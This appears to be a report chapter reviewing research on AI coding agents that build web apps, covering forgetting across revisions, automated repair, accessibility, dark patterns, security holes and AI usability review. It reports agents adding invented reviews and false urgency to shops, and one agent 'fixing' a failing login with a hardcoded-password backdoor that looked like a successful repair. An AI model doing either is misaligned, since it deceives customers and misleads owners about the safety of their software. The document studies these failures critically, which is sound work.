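The rate of forgetting was 21.4% for GPT-4o and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are old, and the figures mainly show that forgetting already varied widely between models. It typically happened when several requests concerned the same part of a page. For example, if one round adds a button to a section and a later round adds another, the model may rewrite the section with only the new button. The two requests don't conflict, so the client has no reason to expect the first button to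 disappear.

Putting all the requirements into one prompt had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77.5% of tests when it received them all at once and 45.5% when it received them over ten rounds. GPT-4o passed 51.4% with one prompt and 56.0% over ten rounds. Several rounds divide the work into smaller steps, but the output can lose earlier requirements. Most clients don't know all their requirements until they have seen a first version.

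Wu and colleagues also compared written instructions with sketches and marked-up screenshots, and most of the models that could read pictures did worse with the drawings. The most common mistake was to reproduce the drawing without the behaviour it implied, such as adding arrows that don't move the gallery. But GPT-4o had made the drawings, and only 76% of those that people checked matched the intended request. When a better model drew them, Qwen3-VL-30B's pass rate rose from 39.1% to 53.1%, almost the same as its 54.1% with written instructions. Two weaker models improved less. Bad drawings therefore caused much of the apparent difficulty with pictures. A designer who marks up a screenshot should still write down what each control does.

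Webdev-Bench, built by Dou and colleagues, tests newer models on 40 projects that combine copying, new features and changes. The projects include requirements to leave certain behaviour alone. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65.1 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 59.6. WebCoder-27B scored 72.8, but its developers also designed the benchmark and trained the model on similar tasks.

### Vague requests and a failed dashboard

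In all of these tests, the client says fairly clearly what they want. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests vague requests, such as one for a shopping site with a product list, a basket and user accounts. Each of the 50 requests has a detailed specification that the coding agent never sees, which covers details such as what should happen when someone tries to buy a product that is out of stock. Another agent tests the site against this specification in a browser, and a model turns the failures into feedback in ordinary language. The coding agent then revises the site.

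| Model | Tests passed by first version | After one revision | After two revisions | Projects with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.6% | 82.1% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 46% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 26.9% | 44.7% | 53.7% | 14% |

GPT-5.4 passed about nine tests in ten on average, but 24 of its 50 projects still failed at least one test after two revisions. The other 26 (52%) passed all their tests. A project has almost 16 tests on average, so if GPT-5.4 had a 90% chance of passing each one and its failures were independent, only about 19% of its projects would pass them all. The actual share is higher because failures concentrate in certain projects.

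In response to one request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a dashboard for planning a rural guest house's revenue. The first version had a dial for setting a value, a chart of revenue and profit, and a pie chart of costs. It met 7 of its 11 criteria. The feedback described each of the four faults in about a sentence, without explaining the cause.

| Part of the page | Fault that the feedback described | After the revision |
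|---|---|---|
| Dial | Dragging it does not change the number in the input box | Fixed |
| Revenue chart | A placeholder appears where the curves should be | Fixed |
| Break-even point | Nothing marks where profit crosses zero | Not fixed |
| Cost pie chart | Choosing another plan does not change it | Fixed |

The break-even point is harder than the other three because the program has to calculate it. Suppose the guest house loses €200 a month with 40 booked nights and makes €100 with 50. Profit crosses zero two thirds of the way between them, at about 47 nights, a number that isn't in the data. Wang and colleagues think that such a fault needs either another round or more detailed feedback. For example, someone could write that the program should find the two neighbouring points where profit changes from negative to positive, calculate where the line between them crosses zero, and put a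 labelled marker there. That person needs to understand the calculation but not how to program it.

In another project, a social media site showed the name of an uploaded photo instead of a thumbnail. The feedback was accurate, but the model treated the problem as one with the label and left the picture out. A better instruction would be to make the page read the chosen file and display it.

The researchers also give an example of success, a page that ranks suppliers and shows a chart for each. It passed 6 of its 16 tests at first, then 11, and finally 14. The two tests it still failed covered comparing several suppliers on one chart and handling data that the chart could not draw.

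Feedback helped more than a more detailed request did. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the full specification from the start, both passed 68.1% of tests in a single attempt. With a vague request and two revisions in the same coding tool, they passed 88.1% and 89.4%, respectively. With up to eight rounds in total, Sonnet passed every test on all 50 projects. However, the feedback came from tests based on the hidden specification. A client who has only a general idea of the site will notice and report far fewer faults, so the model will fix fewer of them.

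### Repair by looking at the page

A model can also produce the feedback. In the simplest kind of automated repair, a program opens the generated page and takes a screenshot, a model lists what looks wrong, and another call to a model rewrites the code. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) tested up to three such cycles on 600 real requests. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code, criticised the page and made the repairs.

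A language model scored the pages from 1 to 10 on appearance, whether they did the task, and code quality. Sonnet's average rose from 7.58 to 7.96 after one cycle of looking at the page and revising it, then to 8.02 and 8.05 after the second and third. About 80% of the improvement came in the first cycle. The number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rose from about 6,400 to 37,600 after one cycle and 131,600 after three. One cycle therefore seems worthwhile for most pages, but a third uses many more tokens for very little improvement.

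Sansford and colleagues report their largest gain for Sonnet, 10.8%, from keeping the best version of each page instead of the last. This figure is probably too high, because the same judge chose the best version and scored it, and the highest of four uncertain scores tends to be partly due to luck. Keeping earlier versions is still sensible, since the first version was the best in 14% of tasks.

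The criticism itself matters. A smaller model, based on Qwen, improved by 6.2% after one cycle with a critic but by only 1.5% when the researchers just asked it to refine its code. In RefCraft, GPT-6 Astra, a stronger and newer model, raised its average score from 47.4 points to 52.1 after looking at its first versions and revising them. Part of that gain may come from the extra work rather than from looking.

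A critic that sees only screenshots can detect text covering a photo, but it can't tell whether the order button works. Wu and colleagues therefore built AceCoder, a repair tool in which an agent uses the site after each round and checks it against the latest request and all earlier ones. With GPT-4o and written instructions, this raised the share of tests passed from 56.0% to 65.3% and cut the forgetting rate from 21.4% to 0.4%.

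In a variant of AceCoder whose agent checked only the latest request, the forgetting rate was still 16.1%. In another, a model criticised the work from the conversation alone, without using the site, and the pass rate was only 58.8%. Repeating all the earlier requests in every round was enough to lower forgetting to 6.3%, and any chatbot user can easily do the same. AceCoder helped less when the instructions were drawings. GPT-4o's forgetting rate fell only from 8.0% to 7.2%, because the checking agent also had trouble interpreting the drawings.

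Even with AceCoder, GPT-4o failed about a third of the tests. The gains in Asuka-Bench were much larger, but they came with both stronger models and feedback from someone who knew what the site should do. An agent that checks its own work can find a button that doesn't respond, but it can't discover that a restaurant's kitchen needs ten minutes' notice for an order unless somebody has written that down.

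### Which faults still need a person

Strong models now rarely leave out parts of a page. After two revisions, GPT-5.4 passed 98% of Asuka-Bench's tests for whether an element was on the page, 90% of those for whether features worked, and 86% of those for unusual or invalid input. Colours seldom need correction when the client has supplied an example, and the essential functions GPT-6 Astra builds usually work. Models can fix many but not all crowded or badly spaced layouts when they review their work.

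The remaining faults are mostly in the links between parts of a page. Peng and colleagues sorted 2,750 failures from the eight models they tested by main cause. The largest group, 31%, was badly organised or unreadable information, such as overlapping chart labels. In another 21%, a value did not update after something it depended on had changed, and in 17% a control was visible but not connected to anything. Omitted requirements made up 15%, and contradictions with an outside system 11%. These shares include failures by weak models, but Claude Opus 4.7 made several of the same mistakes. For example, it built a drone simulator with a test button, a results panel and a pass-or-fail verdict. When an agent changed the drone's settings, the page displayed the new settings but returned the same results every time.

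The equivalent in the burger app would be a total that stays the same when the customer chooses a larger portion. A screenshot would show a plausible portion, price and total, so a reviewer can find the fault only by changing the portion and watching the total.

The experiments with repeated feedback suggest that strong models can repair most faults of this kind once they have a clear description. People therefore have less code to write but still need to find the faults and explain them precisely. For the burger chain, this means writing a short list of actions and expected results before the first prompt: ordering two burgers, changing one portion, going back to the menu, reloading the page, entering a quantity of zero and trying to buy something that has sold out. A coding agent can turn the list into automatic browser tests, but a person should check that each test fails when the feature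 is broken. The team then runs the whole list after every change, even one that seems to affect only the colour of a button. Accessibility and security require separate checks, even if the app passes all these tests.

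## Audits for accessibility, deceptive design and security

A web app can pass every test of its features and still shut out blind users, trick people into buying extras or show customers' addresses to strangers. The person who commissioned the app is unlikely to notice, because she can see the screen, wants the sales and only logs in as herself. The harm falls on other people, often long after the launch, so someone has to check for these faults deliberately.

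### What accessibility requires

The main standard for accessible websites is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium. Its four principles are that people must be able to perceive the content, operate the controls and understand both, and that the code must be robust enough to work with aids such as screen readers, which read a page aloud. Each principle has guidelines, and each guideline has success criteria that a page passes or fails. Accessibility laws in the United States and Europe make failures a legal risk.

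Some criteria are numerical. The contrast between text and its background is

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The usual minimum is 4.5 for normal text and 3 for large text. White text on a bright orange (#FF8C00) that might suit a burger brand reaches only 2.3. People with good eyesight can read it easily, which is why they tend to approve it.

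Other criteria depend on the code. Suppose the burger app has a plus sign that adds a burger to the basket. A model might write it like this:

```html
<div onclick="addToBasket()">
  <img src="plus.svg">
</div>
```

With a mouse, this works. But the Tab key skips it, because a `div` is only a box, and a screen reader has no name to read out for the picture. The corrected version looks the same once styled:

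```html
<button type="button" onclick="addToBasket()">
  <img src="plus.svg" alt="Add Smoky Burger to basket">
</button>
```

An automatic checker can calculate contrast and find a button with no name, but it can't judge whether a name is right. An empty description, `alt=""`, tells screen readers to skip a decorative picture. If a developer leaves it on the photo of a burger, the checker treats the photo as decoration and reports nothing. *CodeA11y* (Mowar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened when developers pasted in AI-written code without filling in the descriptions. It also cites earlier research in which automatic tools often found less than half of WCAG violations and raised some false alarms. A clean report therefore means only that the tool found none of the faults it can detect.

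### Model-written pages compared with human ones

Human work sets a low standard for accessibility. A 2024 survey that Mowar and colleagues cite found detectable violations on 95.9% of the top million home pages, with an average of nearly 57 errors per page.

*Human or LLM?* (Suh and Malek, 2025) compared the accessibility of human-written and model-written code for ten established websites whose code is public. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder each summarised every block of interface code, and a separate session of the same model rewrote the block from the summary alone. Two automatic checkers, IBM's and QualWeb, then counted the elements that could break an accessibility rule and measured the percentage that did. IBM's checker found violations in 42.5% of these elements in the human code and about 35% in each model's code.

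GPT-4o made about half as many contrast faults as the human developers and over 70% fewer faults in picture descriptions. It did worse on ARIA, a set of attributes that identify a custom component and its state to a screen reader. Without them, for example, a screen reader can't announce whether a menu built from plain boxes is open.

GPT-4o's code was better than the human code on six of the ten sites, and two sites account for about four fifths of its average advantage. The models rebuilt pages that people had already laid out, so the experiment does not show how accessible a site is when an agent designs it from scratch.

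*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines 90 sites that coding agents built from descriptions that never mentioned accessibility. "Vibe coding" means making software by describing it to an AI system, with little or no inspection of the code. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, and the projects were a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. A program used each site as a visitor would while three checkers examined it at set points, because some faults appear only after someone opens a menu or fills in a form.

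None of the 90 sites was fully accessible. They averaged about 80 faulty elements, and every one failed on contrast. Yet 80 of them had perfect scores for functionality, and sites that worked well were no more likely to be accessible. The choice of model affected accessibility, but more reasoning effort did not significantly improve it. The agent mentioned accessibility at some point in nearly half of the runs with readable reasoning, but it did not carry out an accessibility check in any run.

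The 80 faulty elements and the 57 errors on an average home page show that detectable faults are normal in both models' and people's work, so a team has no reason to assume that newer agents have dealt with them. The two counts can't be used to conclude that models have become worse than people, because Huq and colleagues used three checkers over a whole visit and the survey covered only home pages.

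### Does asking for accessibility help?

Many developers don't ask coding assistants for accessible code. Mowar and colleagues gave 16 developers, most of them students, tasks on two real websites with and without GitHub Copilot, and didn't tell them that the study was about accessibility. None of them mentioned accessibility to Copilot, including the two who knew of WCAG, and using Copilot made no significant difference to how accessible their work was.

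When people do ask, the results are inconsistent. Suh and Malek tried several ways of asking, and the table gives the share of elements with violations for each.

| How the code was produced | IBM checker: GPT-4o | IBM checker: Qwen | QualWeb: GPT-4o | QualWeb: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that does not mention accessibility | 34.7% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| Request to follow accessibility guidelines | 38.6% | 37.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
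| Request with right and wrong examples | 44.9% | 44.4% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Request, then the model reviews its own code | 38.1% | 42.3% | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| No request at first, then repairs from a list of specific faults | 29.2% | 30.0% | 11.2% | 10.7% |

General requests mostly made accessibility slightly worse. The models added accessibility attributes where they did not belong, and these conflicted with the existing code. In the method in the last row, a second model examined the finished code against one checker's rules and listed the faults, the first model repaired only those, and the other checker scored the result. This worked better on IBM's checker, but on QualWeb the gain was tiny for Qwen and absent for GPT-4o.

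*Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review, describes a contrasting study in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote home pages for banking apps. After the models reviewed and corrected their own pages, experts rated the severity of the remaining issues at zero on a scale from 0 to 4. A single home page is a much easier task than a site with forms and changing content, which may explain the difference.

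Current agents seem to respond better to detailed instructions. Huq and colleagues rebuilt 24 of their sites twice, each time with a different skill (an instruction file for agents). A general accessibility skill raised the average accessibility score from 88.1 to 92.1. A skill with scripts for calculating contrast raised the score to 92.6 and cut the prevalence of contrast faults from 12.5% to 4.0%. Still, no site became fully accessible. The general skill also lowered the score for working functions by an average of 19 points, a large loss for a four-point gain in accessibility.

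Tools can also add a request for accessible code when developers don't think to. Mowar and colleagues built a Copilot extension for developers who know nothing about accessibility. It uses a checker's error log and reminds developers to replace placeholder descriptions. In a test with 20 new developers, those using the extension were significantly more likely to produce accessible code.

The burger chain's cheapest useful step is to run a checker at every stage of an order, including with the basket open and an error message showing, and to give the agent the specific faults it finds. Somebody should then order a meal using only the keyboard and read every picture description. Customers who use screen readers still need to try the app, because they will notice if it announces a new total at the wrong moment or not at all.

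### Deceptive design in generated shops

Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, steer people into choices that benefit the business and harm them. Familiar examples are a countdown for an offer that never ends and a pre-ticked newsletter box. Unlike accessibility faults, which usually come from neglect, deceptive designs can be an effective way to meet a client's request.

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build pages for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. Ten made a product overview, and ten made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Participants then asked ChatGPT for two revisions to sell more of the shop's own shoe or get more sign-ups. The researchers kept only conversations with neutral prompts, which named a goal but no design element or pressure tactic. One participant, for instance, asked for ideas "to get even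 more sign up".

Six of the 20 pages contained a deceptive pattern in their first version, and all 20 did in their final version, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The final pages included invented discounts (18 instances), testimonials (11), time-limited offers (11) and low-stock messages (seven). ChatGPT explained that urgency and scarcity would make customers act faster. It advised caution in only one of the 20 conversations, saying that a pre-ticked box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". Seventeen participants were satisfied with their page, and only four raised moral concerns when asked.

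The finding that every final page was deceptive depends on a broad definition. The researchers counted a shop listing its own shoe first, which many people would call ordinary selling. A discount is honest if the shop honours it. Invented reviews are harder to defend. A generated page needs sample text, but a shop owner who publishes the invented reviews is lying to customers.

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale, without human participants. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) wrote 1,080 shop components of 15 types, such as baskets and sign-up forms, and explained their design choices. Interaction designers found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components. The rate was 100% for banners showing current deals, 82% for forms to cancel a membership and under 6% for search panels. Some of the cancellation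 forms only let the customer pause the membership.

The share of deceptive components rose from 52.5% when the prompt stated no goal to 68.3% when it listed common business targets. One of those targets was to minimise abandoned baskets, which is very close to what the burger chain wants from its new app.

The definition of deceptive design is also broad here. The most common finding was colour chosen to push people into acting, which the designers often identified from the model's explanation rather than from the component itself. The same red button could therefore count as deceptive or harmless depending on the reason given. Another frequent finding was a sign-up form without a privacy policy, though a complete site might show the policy elsewhere.

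It is unclear whether human designers do better. Both teams compare their results with a 2019 survey by Mathur and colleagues, which found deceptive patterns on at least 11.1% of 11,000 shopping sites. That survey detected patterns in text, so it would have missed most of those that rely on colour or layout. This limitation probably also explains much of the contrast in the next table, which divides the deceptive elements in each study into five types.

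| Type | What it does | Generated components | Human-made shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Uses colour, size or missing information to favour one choice | 63.2% | 5.6% |
| Forced action | Makes people register or take an extra step to continue | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Social engineering | Uses urgency, scarcity, guilt or other people's behaviour | 14.0% | 91.0% |
| Obstruction | Makes it hard to leave or undo something | 3.4% | 1.7% |
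| Sneaking | Hides or delays relevant information | 3.4% | 1.4% |

Telling a model not to produce deceptive designs helps less than one would expect. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested Gemini and DeepSeek on six types of component, with 72 components for each prompt. Without a stated goal, 54.2% of the components were deceptive. The share was 48.6% with a plain instruction to avoid manipulative patterns, 45.8% with a list of forbidden practices, and 38.9% with a list of human values such as privacy, autonomy and informed consent. These differences were not statistically significant overall, and they came almost entirely from Gemini. With the list of values, Gemini's deceptive components fell from 22 out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

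Asking a model to fix a finished page is no more reliable. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o removed suspected dark patterns in 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones. Specialists can find dark patterns, but they need agreed rules. The four designers in the main experiment disagreed a great deal at first and had to write a handbook before their judgements matched.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published counts for 2026 models. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* proposes an audit of coding agents, visual interface generators and low-code builders, but reports no results. Newer models may well refuse to invent reviews or at least label them as samples. Until someone measures this, the burger chain should check for itself. It can trace every claim on the screen to real data, so that "only three left" appears only when the kitchen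 has three left. It can also count the taps needed to accept an offer and to decline it. Someone who isn't responsible for the sales figures should make the final judgement.

### A missing check on who may read a record

One of the most common security faults is a failure to check that a user is allowed to see the record they request. Suppose a customer's receipt opens at a web address that ends in "orders/1042". Before sending the receipt, the server should confirm that order 1042 belongs to the customer who is logged in. Without that check, she can change the number to 1043 and read a stranger's name, address and order.

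Ordinary tests don't reveal this fault, which security specialists call broken access control. The customer asks for her own order and gets it, so the feature appears to work. Hiding other people's orders from the menu doesn't fix the fault, because anyone can send a request to the server without using the menu.

*BaxBench* (2025) was an early test of whether models could write correct and secure server-side code for apps. Its 392 tasks combined 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. The best of the 11 models tested rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure. Models have changed too much since then for these results to describe current ones.

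Evidence from real apps is more recent. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 public projects built with Claude Code or Lovable. They included a project only if AI had made the first version and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. They then audited 200 live web apps from this collection.

They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of them of high or critical severity, and 91% of the apps had at least one. Broken access control affected 64% of the apps. Injection, in which a site treats something a visitor typed as a command, affected 54%, and faulty log-in checks affected 51.5%. Even small apps, with up to 5,000 lines of code, averaged about two vulnerabilities each.

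The researchers selected for apps that probably had little human review, so these results don't show what happens when a professional team checks an agent's work. They also don't measure how well any particular model performs, because people built the apps at different times with whatever the tools then offered.

A fair comparison with human developers is also missing. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes a well-known list of web risks, reports broken access control in 3.7% of applications. Deng, Fan and Meng print that figure beside their own 64% but warn against comparing the two directly, because the surveys covered different software and looked for faults in different ways. Four AI audits and two human reviewers will find more faults in any app than a routine scan does. A fair comparison would require auditing human-written apps of similar size just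 as thoroughly.

### How the holes get in, and what closes them

Deng, Fan and Meng traced each vulnerability through the project's history. About 13.5% of the vulnerabilities came from something like the forgetting seen in coding agents over several rounds of changes. In one app, the agent added a key check to new parts of the server but not to 11 older entry points. Another app had a code comment about adding password verification later, but nobody added it, so the live app let people in without checking their passwords.

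A further 23.1% arose because the agent put a working demo ahead of safety. When a log-in service returned an error, one agent bypassed it by adding a second log-in route with a fixed password in the code, which looked to the owner like a successful repair.

The remaining 63.4% came from gaps in knowledge, where neither the user nor the agent recognised what the app needed. Users sometimes asked for the unsafe design. One instructed the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount and is easy to break.

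Deng, Fan and Meng reduced vulnerabilities most by prompting for software ready for real use and by setting up agents with extra security safeguards, but neither method eliminated them. A general request for security doesn't include rules that only the business knows, such as whether a branch manager may see orders from other branches, so someone has to write down who may read and change each kind of record.

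AI auditors are also useful if a person checks their reports. The researchers ran two coding agents on each app, with two sets of security instructions, and got 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing faults that the agents had not introduced left 2,125 candidates, of which 56% proved to be real. Asking an agent to fix everything on the raw list would therefore lead to many unnecessary changes to working code. However, two outside specialists who examined 20 of the apps without seeing the reports found no additional faults.

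The burger chain can test access to its pages without a specialist. It creates two customer accounts, places an order with each, and tries to open the first customer's receipt while logged in as the second. It then tries to open the kitchen's pages while logged out. The team can add these checks to the automatic tests it runs after every change. An app that takes payments and stores home addresses still needs a security specialist before launch, to look for faults the team doesn't know to test for.

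## How accurately AI finds faults in a design

In the security audits, people still had to separate the AI auditors' real findings from their false alarms. If AI reviewers were more accurate about usability, they could take over much of the correction that people still do. But usability faults, such as a button that customers overlook, are harder to confirm than security holes, some of which a tester can demonstrate by typing in a web address. Researchers therefore usually compare a model's reports with a list of problems from human experts.

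### Wrong reports and missed faults

An AI reviewer can report faults that aren't real and miss faults that are. Precision measures the first kind of error and recall the second:

precision = real faults reported / all faults reported

recall = real faults reported / all real faults

A reviewer can get perfect precision by mentioning only one glaring fault, or perfect recall by objecting to everything on the screen, but either way the other score will be low.

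In March 2025, Jackie Ianni and Serena Hillman, two UX researchers at Microsoft, compared AI tools with a human expert. Holst (2025), in *AI Heuristic UX Evaluations with a 95% Accuracy Rate (Human-Level Accuracy)*, gives their results as accuracy rates of 50%, 62%, 67% and 75%. "Accuracy" here means precision, the share of a tool's suggestions that were right. Holst co-founded Baymard, a company that studies the usability of online shops.

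One tool reached 75% accuracy, but only with settings that greatly reduced the number of suggestions. It then found only 3 of the 16 issues that the expert had found on the same page, a recall of about 19%. If those three were its only correct suggestions, it made four, one of them wrong. A manager who hears that a tool is 75% accurate might expect it to find 12 of the 16 issues.

### From ChatGPT-4 to the models of 2026

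Baymard ran an earlier test, in about 2023, of ChatGPT-4 on 12 screenshots of online shops whose problems its auditors already knew. It puts the accuracy at 20%. Nielsen's *Unreliability of AI in Evaluating UX Screenshots* reports that Baymard judged that 19% of the suggestions would improve the site, 72% would make no difference and 9% would do harm. Some of the useless advice was out of date, because shoppers had become used to details of checkout forms that once confused them.

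ChatGPT-4 found 24% of the problems on individual screens. But 43% of all the problems on these sites arose between screens, where a model that sees only single screenshots cannot find them. It therefore found about 14% of all the problems (24% of the remaining 57%).

In *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) built a Figma plugin that used GPT-4 to carry out heuristic evaluations. The model read a list of usability principles and a text description of each element's type, position, size and colour, but could not see the screen. *Standardizing the Evaluation of Usability Test Results* (Kuang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the model's performance as 60.3% precision and 38% recall.

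Twelve designers also used the plugin over several rounds of revision, and its feedback became less useful as their designs improved. This may be partly because a better design has fewer faults to find, while the number of false alarms stays the same. Suppose a model finds 40% of the faults on a screen and always raises three false alarms. If the screen has ten faults, four of the model's seven reports are correct, a precision of 57%. If the screen has three faults, the model finds 1.2 on average, and its precision falls to 29%. An AI reviewer that does well on a beginner's mockup may therefore raise mostly false alarms on a screen from one of the best design agents.

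*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) reports much better results for AI. Models that evaluated two apps from images found 73% and 77% of the usability issues, a higher share than five experienced evaluators found. These figures don't measure false alarms, and two apps are a small sample, but they show that AI can achieve higher recall than it did in Baymard's test.

The results also depend on the list of problems that researchers use as the answer key. No human evaluator finds every problem (Stanford lecture slides, 2025). Suppose an app has 20 real problems and an expert lists 12 of them. A model makes 12 reports, of which ten are real but only five are on the expert's list. Measured against that list, the model's precision is 42%, although its true precision is 83%. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) found some evidence of this. AI tools discovered many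 defects that weren't already in the comparison, but they also produced more false alarms and duplicates than human inspectors. The inspectors had the highest precision and overall coverage, and people and AI together did best.

A team also needs to know how serious each problem is to decide which to fix first. Platt and Luchs (2025), in *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, had GPT-4o apply Nielsen's ten usability principles to 30 websites, three times each. The model was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but less so about how serious it was. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake. On severity, however, a study summarised in *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings were comparable to people's, though the models also reported issues that didn't exist.

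In *UXBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 41 working websites. Each model used the site in a browser and could finish early only after trying enough of the pages and controls. It then wrote a report, which Claude Code used to repair the site. Finally, GPT-5.4-Mini scored the site from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of usability.

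The original sites averaged 3.27 and the repaired ones between 3.41 and 3.49. Even the best reports, from GPT-5.4, closed only about 13% of the gap between the original average and full marks. Scores for the feedback a site gives after an action rose by 0.24 to 0.44 points, but scores for the flow of a task rose by only 0.03 to 0.12.

These gains depend on the report, the repair and the scoring together, so a good report could have produced a small gain because the repair was poor. The main results compare the repaired sites only with the originals, and Claude Code might have improved the sites somewhat without any report. Six people with UX or front-end experience rated the repaired sites without knowing which model's report had been used for each one. They broadly agreed that the stronger reports led to better sites, but not on the exact order of the models. All eight models date from early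 2026 or earlier, and the strongest models now available may do better.

### Baymard's UX-Ray and narrow questions

Baymard sells its own review tool, UX-Ray, which uses language models for a much smaller job. A model answers a question about one part of a page, such as whether a shop's filters appear as checkboxes, links or plain text, often by choosing from only two to ten options. It doesn't judge whether the pattern is good. Baymard's staff spent eight years linking more than 8,000 common interface components to verdicts based on research with shoppers, and the recommendations come from the same research.

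As of May 2026, UX-Ray covers 346 of Baymard's 700 or more usability guidelines. Holst reports that the tool agreed with Baymard's auditors at least 95% of the time on 79 websites, when both worked from the same screenshots. Baymard has an interest in this result and employs the auditors who supplied the right answers. The figure is high partly because Baymard adds a guideline to UX-Ray only after the tool has reached 95% on it, which so far excludes about half of the guidelines.

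Agreement on a fixed list of questions also measures something different from the precision of open-ended advice. Suppose a shop breaks 50 of the 346 guidelines, and UX-Ray gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time on broken and respected guidelines alike. On average, it will report 47.5 of the 50 real faults, plus 14.8 false alarms from the other 296 guidelines. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is 47.5/62.3, or about 76%. With these invented numbers, UX-Ray would be about as precise as the best tool in the Microsoft comparison but would find far more of the faults. Baymard offers its line-by-line results, so a buyer should be able to work out the real figures.

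The more important advantage may be that UX-Ray's mistakes are easy to recognise. If it reports that a product page marks extra photos with dots when the page shows thumbnails, anyone who looks at the page can reject the finding. An open-ended reviewer's mistakes can be harder to spot because they sound sensible. It might advise replacing the thumbnails with dots for a calmer look, although one large American retailer's conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, rose by 1% after it changed from dots to thumbnails, according to Holst.

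Models can answer even narrow questions about a design incorrectly. Mao, Fang and colleagues asked models 2,000 questions about screenshots of mobile apps in *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026). Each question concerned one of eight kinds of fault and had two or three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 40% of the time. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best general model they tested, with a small Qwen model they trained on these faults.

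| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A text bubble covers a button | 55% | 88% |
| A pop-up has no close button | 77% | 79% |
| A pop-up interferes with the page's close button | 53% | 77% |
| Several pop-ups are open at once | 66% | 94% |
| Average of all eight | 65.5% | 79.6% |

Training on a specific fault clearly helps, but even a model with 80% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. Mao and colleagues tested on a balanced mix of screens with and without the fault, whereas most screens in a real app don't have a given fault. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on both kinds of screen, and 5 screens in 100 have a covered button. It will flag 4 of the 5 faulty screens and 19 of the other 95, so only 4 of its 23 reports, or 17%, will be right.

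Some errors probably occur because the model misses or misidentifies parts of the screen before it judges usability. For example, a model that hasn't located the close button is unlikely to be able to tell whether something covers it. In *MUIAnno* (2026), a test of how well models identify the parts of a mobile screen, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 58% of the elements, and 53% of the elements it reported were correct.

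### How often model judges agree with designers

Detailed criteria also help models compare whole designs. In the FigmaEval benchmark, Huang and colleagues had three judges each score the same apps in three ways and compared the results with designers' blind choices between pairs of apps.

| What the judges scored | Agreement with designers' choices | Agreement on the ranking of models (Kendall's τ) |
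|---|---|---|
| One overall impression | 65.6% | 0.600 |
| Six broad dimensions | 71.2% | 0.733 |
| 22 criteria with described scoring levels | 76.58% | 0.764 |

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a value of 0.764 means the judges and the designers put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. As in the earlier benchmarks, the ranking of models is more reliable than the verdict on any single pair of designs.

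Huang and colleagues don't report how often designers agreed with one another, so it is unclear how much the judges could still improve. In the earlier study of mobile screens, about three quarters of designers typically preferred the same screen. On pairs like those, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a single designer only about 75% of the time. The maximum should be higher for FigmaEval, whose pairs were probably easier because some compared a very strong model with a weak one.

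A judge can also pick the right app for the wrong reasons, so these figures don't show that its comments on particular faults are correct. Agreement can be much higher when each criterion is specific. In Nielsen Norman Group's test of two forms, it reached about 96% after calibration.

### Simulated users and recordings of real ones

Companies often settle design questions with an A/B test, showing two versions of a page to different visitors and counting how many take the desired action. Simulated users might give a similar answer without real visitors. Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptUI*, tested simulated users on 300 pairs of designs for which an A/B test had already found the winner. They tested each pair in both orders, because models may favour a picture for its position.

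| Model | Right when the winner came first | Right when the winner came second | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 84.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 89.8% | 31.1% |
| PerceptUI | 62.1% | 86.4% | 44.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the second picture, whichever design it showed. A designer who asked only once would get a plausible explanation for a choice that depended largely on the order of the pictures.

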